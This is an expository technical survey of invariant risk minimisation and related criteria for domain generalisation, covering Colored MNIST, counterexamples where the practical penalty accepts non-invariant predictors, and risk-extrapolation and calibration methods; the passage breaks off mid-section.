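# Relaxed invariance criteria in domain generalisation and the trade-off between invariance and fit to the training distribution

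## Learning across environments and the original invariance criterion

Domain generalisation is the problem of using labelled data from several places or times to build a predictor that works in a new setting. A developer might train on scans from four hospitals and install the result at a fifth, from which no labelled scans exist. Researchers call each source an environment, or domain, and treat it as its own joint probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. One family of methods tries to keep only the relations between input and label that hold in every training environment. The reference point for this family is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Much of the later work loosens IRM, tightens it or looks for a substitute. All of it faces a trade-off, because a predictor restricted to stable relations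 usually fits the training data less well than one that can use every relation.

The standard illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert, so a network can score well by relying on the colour of the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Landscape colour is a spurious feature, which is a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that colour is unreliable. Developers commonly pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards this evidence.

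### Average risk and worst-environment risk

Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, that is, its expected loss on data from that environment. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of these risks over the training environments. That is a sensible aim if future data will come from the same mixture. For new environments, Arjovsky and colleagues set a different goal, the worst-environment risk

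$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes environments that nobody has sampled. Nobody can compute this quantity, so every method in the field needs some stand-in for it.

An obvious substitute is the largest risk among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, any minimiser of this risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Minimising it therefore amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments, and a spurious feature that helps in all of them still helps after reweighting.

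Their small regression problem illustrates the difficulty. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so that $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. One training environment has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other has $\sigma^2=20$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, or roughly 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Least squares puts most of the weight on $X_2$ because this reduces the mean squared error to below 1, compared with 10 and 20 for the regression on $X_1$ alone. But if an intervention in a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, the regression on both variables is wrong by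 almost a million, while the regression on $X_1$ alone is unaffected.

### From causal prediction to IRM

The idea of looking for stable regressions is older than IRM. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given exactly its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on anything other than $Y$. To infer causes from this invariance, the method tests whether a regression of $Y$ on each subset of the input variables has the same coefficients and residual distribution in all environments. It reports only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, the chance of reporting a variable that is not a cause is at most 5%. With a single environment, the method reports nothing because the empty subset also passes.

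This procedure is cautious, but it does not work for images. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and individual pixels do not cause labels. The requirement on residuals is also stricter than necessary for prediction. In the regression problem above, the test would reject $X_1$ because the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation. They split the predictor into a featuriser $\varphi$, which maps the input to a representation, and a classifier $w$, which maps the representation to a prediction, so that $f=w\circ\varphi$. (The last stage keeps the name "classifier" in regression problems too.) The predictor is invariant if the one classifier $w$ is optimal on $\varphi$ in every environment at once, so that no environment on its own would favour a different classifier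 on the same representation. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for one candidate $\varphi$ requires solving a separate minimisation in each training environment. The objective includes the training risk because a representation that discards the whole input satisfies the constraint whenever the average label is the same in every training environment, and only its poor fit rules it out.

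For the two usual losses the constraint has a plainer meaning, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Take one value $z$ of the representation. An unrestricted classifier can output any number at $z$, so its best output there depends only on the labels of the examples that $\varphi$ maps to $z$. Under square loss the best output is the mean label, $m=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\varphi(X)=z]$. Under logistic loss, with labels $-1$ and $+1$, it is $\log\frac{1+m}{1-m}$, which rises strictly with $m$, so that each number fixes the other. A single classifier can therefore be optimal in environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ exactly when

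$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[Y\mid\varphi(X)=z]=\mathbb{E}_{e_2}[Y\mid\varphi(X)=z]$$

for every $z$ that occurs in both. Where a value occurs in only one environment the condition is silent. If the representation gives away which environment an input came from, no values overlap and every classifier problem splits into independent pieces, so the constraint excludes nothing.

Requiring the label to have the same mean given the representation is different from requiring the representation to have the same distribution. Much earlier work takes the second approach, training $\varphi$ so that $\varphi(X)$ has the same distribution in every environment. The approach comes from domain adaptation, where the developer has unlabelled data from the target environment. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021) compares it with two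 alternatives, which are matching the representation separately within each label and matching the label given the representation, as IRM does. Matching the overall distribution of the representation fails when label proportions differ. If half the labels are positive in one environment and nine-tenths in another, identically distributed representations force identically distributed predictions, so a classifier that predicts "positive" half the time in the first environment does so in the second, and gets at least 40% of the cases there wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who gave this example, put the best possible accuracy at 20%, but the two proportions allow up to 60%.) Matching within each label avoids this problem. Shui and colleagues show that it also implies the other two kinds of invariance when every label is equally common in every environment, but without that balance one kind need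 not imply the others.

### Scalar IRM and IRMv1

Nobody trains a deep network on the two-level problem directly. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a usable objective in a few moves.

They first restrict $w$ to linear functions, then use a gradient to measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define an optimum in each environment. This measure varies smoothly, whereas the distance between $w$ and the best linear classifier can jump. In the regression problem, for example, let $\varphi$ scale $X_2$ by a factor $c$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, and a penalty based on distance jumps at exactly $c=0$, which gives the desired representation.

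The split between featuriser and classifier is also redundant. Any invertible map can move from one to the other without changing the predictor, so $w$ can stay fixed while only $\varphi$ learns. For linear classifiers a single number is enough: as Kamath and colleagues prove, the predictors that pass the test with $d$-dimensional linear classifiers are exactly those that pass with a scalar. Set that scalar to 1, and $\varphi$ outputs the prediction itself. Both losses are convex, so $w=1$ is optimal precisely when the derivative there is zero. The result is scalar IRM:

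$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)=0\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The last move turns the constraint into a penalty with weight $\lambda$, which gives the version that people run, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big(R^e(\varphi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|^2\Big).$$

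At $\lambda=0$ this objective is ERM, and as $\lambda$ tends to infinity it approaches scalar IRM. Gradient descent can minimise it, but squaring a noisy gradient estimate overstates the gradient's squared size on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply estimates from two separate random batches.

Two of these changes are computational relaxations, made so that a computer can optimise the criterion. The first restricts the classifier, so $w=1$ has to beat only other multiples of $\varphi$ and not every possible function of it. Under square loss, the scalar condition is $\mathbb{E}_e[(\varphi(X)-Y)\,\varphi(X)]=0$ in each environment, so errors at different predictions can cancel. The ideal criterion instead requires the mean label to match the prediction at each value separately. Every invariant predictor passes the scalar test, but so do some predictors that are not invariant.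 The second relaxation replaces the constraint with a penalty, and any finite $\lambda$ lets the optimiser accept a small violation in exchange for lower loss. Fixing a linear classifier at 1 does not loosen the criterion further, although Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "relaxing" for this step.

### Two meanings of "relaxed"

The literature uses "relaxed" in two senses, which causes confusion. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) write in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that practical objectives are relaxed and lose robustness as a result, they mean computational relaxations, where the researcher still wants full invariance but accepts a cruder test for it. Other researchers deliberately aim for less than full invariance, usually because full invariance discards information that would help in most environments.

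A formula may not show whether a method approximates the invariance criterion or relaxes it. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring only that $w$ come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best risk in each environment. Their reason for changing the requirement is statistical. Label means never match exactly in a finite sample, so an exact constraint is likely to leave only trivial predictors. The same $\varepsilon$ would also admit features whose relation to the label varies slightly between environments, and someone could choose it in order to keep those features. The distinction matters when an experiment goes badly, because a failure of IRMv1 may count against the approximation without counting against the aim of invariance. Anyone who proposes a relaxed criterion has to justify the aim that replaces invariance.

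### Colored MNIST and the two-bit environments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a task built from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled each image 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9, then flipped the label with probability 0.25. They then coloured the image red or green so that the colour disagreed with the final label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Predicting the label from the digit is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment, while predicting it from the colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test environment.

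Over ten runs, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Kamath and colleagues point out that the comparison favours IRMv1, because its settings came from a search that scored candidates partly on the test environment, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. When they drew settings at random for both methods and trained with square loss, IRMv1 still beat ERM in the test environment. But when they picked the IRMv1 network by its training objective alone, as a developer would have to, it did notably worse there than always predicting zero.

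Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits to study the criterion separately from the unpredictable effects of training. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit and differs from the label with probability $a$. The second, $X_2$, represents the colour and differs from the label with probability $b$. The pair $(a,b)$ fully specifies an environment. Colored MNIST corresponds to training on $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$ and testing on $(0.25, 0.9)$.

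Given $X_1=1$, the mean label is 0.5 in both training environments. Given $X_2=1$, it is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, so a representation that reveals $X_2$ violates the invariance condition. The only invariant predictors are $0.5\,X_1$ and the constant zero. IRM selects $0.5\,X_1$, which has the lower risk, and scalar IRM selects it too in this case. ERM's prediction always has the sign of $X_2$, with a magnitude of about 0.89 when the bits agree and 0.31 when they disagree. The table gives the square loss as defined in this set-up, $\tfrac12(f(X)-Y)^2$. The ERM losses in the two training environments are calculated directly from its predictions.

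| Predictor | Loss in (0.25, 0.1) | Loss in (0.25, 0.2) | Loss in (0.25, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Invariant, $0.5\,X_1$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the reversed environment, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and does far worse than a predictor that ignores the input. But the invariant predictor does considerably worse than ERM in both training environments. A fixed predictor's loss is linear in $b$, and here the ERM loss passes 0.375 when $b$ is about 0.30. If no future environment is that far from the training ones, using the invariant predictor increases the loss and brings no benefit.

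In multi-objective optimisation, a solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The objective values of the Pareto optimal solutions form the Pareto front. If the objectives are the two training losses, the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal, because ERM achieves a lower loss on both. This is one reason some researchers treat invariance as an objective in its own right.

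### Four views and what divides them

Researchers have drawn four lessons from IRM's difficulties. Kamath and colleagues stress that its practical form is too loose, and others have proposed stricter criteria to exclude the predictors it wrongly admits. Some researchers find the ideal form too strict and would require invariance only within groups of environments, or only to a chosen degree. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the optimisation, where one weighted sum has to balance two objectives whose gradients conflict. Others doubt that any of these approaches beats ERM, given good data and careful tuning.

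In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's original authors, restates the case for invariance with large language models in mind. He accepts that a system that models the true process may have higher training error than one that exploits spurious correlations. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) find that some penalties built on the same principle eliminate a spurious feature at a finite weight, while others only shrink it as the weight grows.

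Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is how much accuracy on the training distribution a model must give up to be invariant, and whether the loss in the two-bit example is typical or an artefact of how well colour predicts the label there. The second is whether existing benchmarks can show a benefit from invariance if there is one. The third is whether anyone can find an invariant predictor from a handful of environments with feasible computation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the concern behind the third question, which is that a spurious feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors.

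## The objection that the practical penalty accepts predictors that are not invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that their penalty can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant, and gave the example of a predictor that always outputs zero. Rescaling does not change it, so its gradient is zero in every environment, yet it is not invariant if the mean label is nonzero. Its poor fit rules it out, but they left open whether another predictor could have zero gradients and also fit well enough to be selected on training loss. Kamath and colleagues found one in the two-bit environments by making the digit more reliable than it is in Colored MNIST.

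### What a single number cannot detect

Scalar IRM compares a predictor only with multiples of itself. If a predictor is overconfident on some inputs and too cautious on others, no single multiplier can correct both errors. For example, raising every output by a tenth improves the cautious predictions but makes the overconfident ones worse. The best multiplier can therefore be exactly 1 even though the individual predictions are wrong.

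In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), Arjovsky explains why the obvious remedy, testing against a richer class of classifiers, is difficult. With non-linear classifiers, the loss is generally no longer convex, so a zero gradient may mark only a saddle point, where some small changes to the classifier would still reduce the loss.

### The counterexample

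Kamath and colleagues train on the two-bit environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). The digit bit $X_1$ now disagrees with the label only 10% of the time, so it predicts the label better than the colour bit $X_2$ does in both training environments. In the test environment, (0.1, 0.9), the colour's correlation with the label is reversed. The table gives each predictor's output when $X_1=1$, followed by its square loss. The outputs for $X_1=-1$ follow by flipping both bits and the sign of the output.

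| Predictor | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) | Loss in (0.1, 0.2) | Loss in (0.1, 0.25) | Loss in (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the reversed environment, but their own table of predictions gives 0.30. The figure 0.28 is the loss in (0.1, 0.8). The ranking is the same either way.)

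As intended, IRM has a slightly higher training loss than ERM but a much lower loss when the colour reverses. Scalar IRM also has a higher training loss than ERM, but it relies on colour more than ERM does. Its predictor is roughly $0.63X_1+0.33X_2$, while ERM's is $0.69X_1+0.25X_2$.

This predictor passes the gradient test because its errors cancel. When both bits are 1, the mean label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so the predictor's output of 0.956 is too high in both. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, the mean labels are 0.385 and 0.5, so its output of 0.294 is too low in both. The gradient weights each error by the size of the output and by how often the case occurs, and the weighted errors sum to exactly zero in each environment. The ideal criterion rejects the predictor because 0.385 and 0.5 are different mean labels for the same output.

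Increasing the penalty weight makes the problem worse here, because the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM's to scalar IRM's and its coefficient on colour steadily increases.

### Why more environments do not help

A short derivation, which Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's authors, shows where the extra predictor comes from. Write $r=1-2a$ for the correlation between the digit bit and the label, and $s=1-2b$ for the correlation between the colour bit and the label. Take predictors of the form $uX_1+vX_2$, which include every non-zero predictor in the table. The scalar condition, that the mean of the squared prediction equals the mean of prediction times label, becomes

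$$u^2+v^2+2uvrs=ur+vs,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (u^2+v^2-ur)+s\,v(2ur-1)=0.$$

Only $s$ changes between environments. A linear function of $s$ that is zero at two different values is zero everywhere, so any two training environments impose everything that a thousand would. Both parts must vanish. Either $v=0$, which gives the invariant predictor $rX_1$ and the constant zero, or

$$u=\frac{1}{2r},\qquad v=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4r^2}}.$$

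These last two solutions use the colour and exist only if $r^2>\tfrac12$, so the digit's error rate $a$ must be below about 0.1464 or above about 0.8536 (a digit that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right). Larger samples do not remove these solutions, because the calculation uses the exact distributions.

Scalar IRM then selects the solution with the lowest training loss. With $a=0.1$, this solution uses colour unless the average of $b$ over the training environments lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Extra environments therefore help only if colour is nearly uninformative on average, in which case ERM would hardly use it anyway. Logistic loss has the same problem over a narrower range, when the digit's error rate is below about 0.077.

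The failure in this example affects the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy. All three trained predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the failure. With square loss, these extra solutions never change the predicted label, because $u$ exceeds $v$ whenever the digit is less than perfectly reliable.

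Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the same error rates, using 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. Networks chosen by their own training objective did about as badly as always predicting zero. IRMv1 lost the advantage it had on the original task, but it did not do worse than ERM, although the exact solution would have. It fell behind ERM more visibly when the network processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

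### When the ideal criterion also chooses badly

Part of the problem would remain even if we could compute the ideal criterion. An invariant predictor uses the same rule in every environment, but its loss can still vary, for instance because the labels are noisier in some of them.

Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which this leads to the wrong choice. Two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ sets the environment. The mean label is always $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, so predicting either mean is an invariant rule. No invariant predictor can use both inputs, because their joint relation to the label changes with $\theta$. The rule that uses $X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The rule that uses $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, because $X_2$ is more often zero, and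 so uninformative, as $\theta$ rises.

If every training environment has a negative $\theta$, IRM selects the second rule. Its loss then approaches 0.5 as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, which is no better than ignoring the input, so the first rule was the safer choice. The difference is small in this example, but nothing in the training data indicates it. Requiring the label and the representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would keep the loss constant across environments, but no useful predictor can meet this requirement when label proportions differ between them.

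### Too few environments for the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many environments IRM needs. In their model the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with fixed probabilities, and it determines the means of two groups of hidden features:

$$Z_c\sim\mathcal N(Y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad Z_s\sim\mathcal N(Y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

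The $d_c$ stable features in $Z_c$ have the same parameters in every environment $e$, while the $d_s$ spurious features in $Z_s$ have a mean and variance that depend on $e$. The learner receives a function of all these features that loses no information, and has unlimited data from each training environment.

If that function and the featuriser are both linear, the outcome depends on whether there are more training environments than spurious features, of which there are $d_s$. If there are more, every representation that meets IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier uses only stable features, except for degenerate parameter values. If there are $d_s$ environments or fewer, and the means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best predictor built on stable features, so it scores better on IRM's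 objective.

A vector $p$ of length 1 combines the spurious features into one number, $p\cdot Z_s$. In environment $e$, the log-odds of a positive label rise with this number at the rate $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. The rate is the same in every training environment if $p\cdot\mu_e$ is the same multiple of $\sigma_e^2$ in each. This condition gives one linear equation per environment in $d_s$ unknowns, and the equations have a solution as long as they do not outnumber the unknowns. The combined feature then has exactly the same relation to the label in every training environment, but the relation changes in a new environment with a different mean.

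This failure differs from the two-bit one. The mean label given the combined feature is the same in all the training environments, so the ideal criterion accepts the feature, as scalar IRM does. More environments would remove the failure, but a stricter test on the same environments might not.

Rosenfeld and colleagues go further and give a solution that uses only spurious features. Under a mild condition on class balance, it makes fewer errors than the best stable predictor in every environment where the combined spurious feature separates the two labels more cleanly than the stable features do. In their simulations with unit variance, this typically holds until there are about $d_s-d_c$ environments.

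An experiment with three stable and six spurious features checked how many training environments IRM needs. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM usually did about as well as ERM, and its accuracy collapsed like ERM's when the spurious correlations reversed. With seven or more, it performed much like the best stable predictor. But training was unstable and required careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate to keep IRM from falling back to the ERM solution.

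For linear regression with inputs of dimension $d$ and a representation of rank $r$, the guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied environments and does not cover cases with fewer. An example of this size would need nine environments, compared with seven for Rosenfeld and colleagues. For images, where $d$ is the number of pixels, the guarantee would require an enormous number of environments.

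### A non-linear predictor that looks invariant in training

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove a degree of freedom in the non-linear case, but could not prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. They draw balls around each training environment's two cluster centres, $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's data. They then construct a featuriser that outputs only the stable features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The classifier on top uses the ERM coefficients.

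In training, this predictor almost always coincides with the best stable one. With unit variances, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. For 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon=1.5$ this is about 3 in $10^{14}$. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference. But if the spurious means in a new environment are far enough from all the training centres, nearly every input falls outside the balls and the predictor becomes ERM. When the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed, it can be wrong on almost 97.5% of cases. The same construction passes several later penalties, including one on unequal risks.

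The theorem proves that a bad near-optimal solution exists, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it. The network would have to learn to recognise when an input is near its training data and apply a different rule when it is not. Kamath and colleagues also note that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

A more ordinary way for a non-invariant predictor to get a small penalty is to fit the training data almost perfectly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the scalar classifier varies. Unless $L$ is large, a network with training loss close to zero therefore gets a small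 penalty whichever features it uses. Colored MNIST largely avoids this problem because a quarter of its labels are flipped, so neither digit nor colour can bring the loss near zero. Large networks that can memorise their training data can still reach a loss near zero.

### How much the counterexamples count against IRMv1

These results do not show that IRMv1 usually fails. In the original Colored MNIST, scalar IRM agrees with IRM because the digit's error rate, 0.25, is well outside the range where the extra solutions exist. Arjovsky and colleagues expected two environments to be enough in many problems, those where the mean labels can match only if the representation isolates the stable feature. In such cases, the number of environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues require is easier to meet than it looks, because a single spurious feature, such as colour, needs only two.

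Experiments on text support this defence. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares IRMv1 with ERM on three classification tasks, using Amazon book reviews, news articles and film plots. For each task, the researchers created a spurious correlation in three ways: by inserting words that depend on the label, by inserting words that depend on a hidden common cause, and by selecting which examples to keep. Each of the nine set-ups had two training environments and a test environment with the correlation reversed. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in all nine test environments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. The largest gain was on film plots, where test accuracy was 14.7% with ERM and 72.8% with IRMv1.

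The advantage also appeared with a real correlation, between gender and profession in biographies. The researchers built ten tasks, each pairing a typically male profession with a typically female one. Although the correlation was real, they again set its strength in each environment, reversed it at test time and flipped a quarter of the labels. Mean test accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

These conditions favour IRMv1. The spurious cue was known in advance, the environments were built to expose it, and in the set-ups with added label noise the stable signal was too unreliable for the two-bit failure to arise. In a harder test, with actors' names inserted into film reviews as misleading cues, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%, and a penalty ten times larger lowered it to 70.4%. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the language model fixed and trained only a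 linear layer on top, which could memorise little of the training data. They caution that IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trained.

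## The case for stricter criteria based on equal risk, calibration and compression

The false solution in the two-bit counterexample satisfies the IRMv1 penalty because the penalty lets errors cancel. Some researchers conclude that invariance is still the right goal but needs a stricter test. Their proposals require equal risk across environments, calibrated probabilities in every environment, or a representation that carries as little information as possible. Each proposal rules out some predictors that IRMv1 accepts, but each also has its own failure cases.

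### Equal risk in every environment

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, start from worst-case training. Give each environment $e$ a weight $q_e$, let the weights sum to one, and minimise the weighted risk under the worst choice of weights. If weights cannot be negative, the worst choice puts everything on the environment with the highest risk. Krueger and colleagues instead let each weight fall as low as $-c$. With $m$ training environments, the worst case is then

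$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\;q_e\ge -c}\ \sum_e q_eR^e(f)=(1+mc)\max_e R^e(f)-c\sum_e R^e(f).$$

Negative weights represent environments outside the range of the training data. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so weighting the training risks by $-7$ and $8$ gives exactly the test risk ($8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$). Some combinations, such as $-10$ and $11$, correspond to no real environment because they would imply a disagreement rate of 120%.

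With two environments, the expression equals the average risk plus $(\tfrac12+c)\,|R^1(f)-R^2(f)|$. A large $c$ therefore forces the two risks together. Krueger and colleagues found that a squared difference trains more stably than an absolute one, and for any number of environments this leads to a penalty on the variance of the risks. The result is variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

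V-REx may increase the risk in the easiest training environment to bring it closer to the risks in the others. This can be worthwhile if future environments differ in the same ways as the training environments, but to a greater degree.

Requiring equal risk rules out the false solution of the two-bit counterexample, whose losses in the two training environments are 0.151 and 0.167. Minimising risk subject to exact equality selects the invariant predictor. A fixed predictor's risk is linear in the colour's error rate $b$, so if it is equal at two values of $b$, it is the same at all of them, including $b=0.5$, where colour carries no information. The invariant predictor is the best one at $b=0.5$, so no other predictor with equal risks can do better. But V-REx only penalises the variance of the risks, and the false solution's two losses are so close that the penalty weight must exceed about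 610 before the invariant predictor achieves a lower objective.

Requiring equal risk also helps with the other example from Kamath and colleagues, in which the ideal criterion selected a rule whose loss grew in new environments. That rule's loss already varies across the training environments, so V-REx penalises it.

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risk can identify causes. Their theorem assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which the inputs include all the causes of the label and the environments come from interventions that leave the label's mechanism unchanged. If the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value, then a linear predictor with the same mean squared error in every environment must have the causal coefficients. If one coefficient were wrong, setting the risk under an intervention equal to the risk without it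 would give a quadratic equation in the value at which the intervention fixes the input. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so the equality cannot hold at three different values. The earlier method of Peters and colleagues compares the whole distribution of the residuals, whereas this one compares only their mean square. But the theorem requires many environments, such as 300 for a problem with 100 inputs.

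On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in the test environment, slightly better than IRMv1 in both. Both methods used the same settings, which were tuned partly on the test environment. V-REx had a clearer advantage when the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At the levels they highlight, IRMv1 never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials for class imbalance, 23.7% for digit imbalance and 2.0% for colour imbalance. These low rates show how sensitive V-REx is to its settings. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, V-REx, IRMv1 and ERM scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another on each of four standard image benchmarks.

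### When label noise differs between environments

V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, whether they arise because the model relies on unstable features or because some environments have noisier labels.

The regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments, shows how badly this can go. A predictor $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ has mean squared error

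$$\big[(a_1+a_2-1)^2+(a_2-1)^2\big]\sigma^2+a_2^2.$$

The error is the same in both environments only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a_1=0$ and $a_2=1$. Requiring equal risk therefore gives a predictor that ignores the cause, $X_1$, and predicts $Y$ from its effect, whereas ERM leaves a little weight on $X_1$. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for a version in which only the noise in the label changes.

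They also confirmed this in simulations, which measured the squared error of the estimated coefficients. In one representative set-up, when the label noise was constant and the noise in the effects varied, the error on the coefficients of the effects was 0.008 for V-REx and 0.001 for IRM. When the label noise varied instead, it was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of the label from each environment's risk did not solve the problem, and it made results worse where the noise was constant. Equal risk is therefore a reasonable requirement only when there is outside reason to think that every environment is equally hard to predict.

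V-REx does not solve memorisation either. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties both fell close to zero, although neither was part of the training objective. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty weight after the network has learned useful features but before it starts to memorise, and they found the timing critical. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx lacks a theoretical account of what its penalty does, and propose a slightly different penalty with a rule for choosing its weight.

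### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require calibration in each environment separately. Suppose that 85% of the patients with an output of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If the hospitals have equal numbers of such patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at 0.9 on the pooled data. But the same output corresponds to different rates of illness in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on something unstable.

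With labels coded as 0 and 1, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f(X)=p]=p$$

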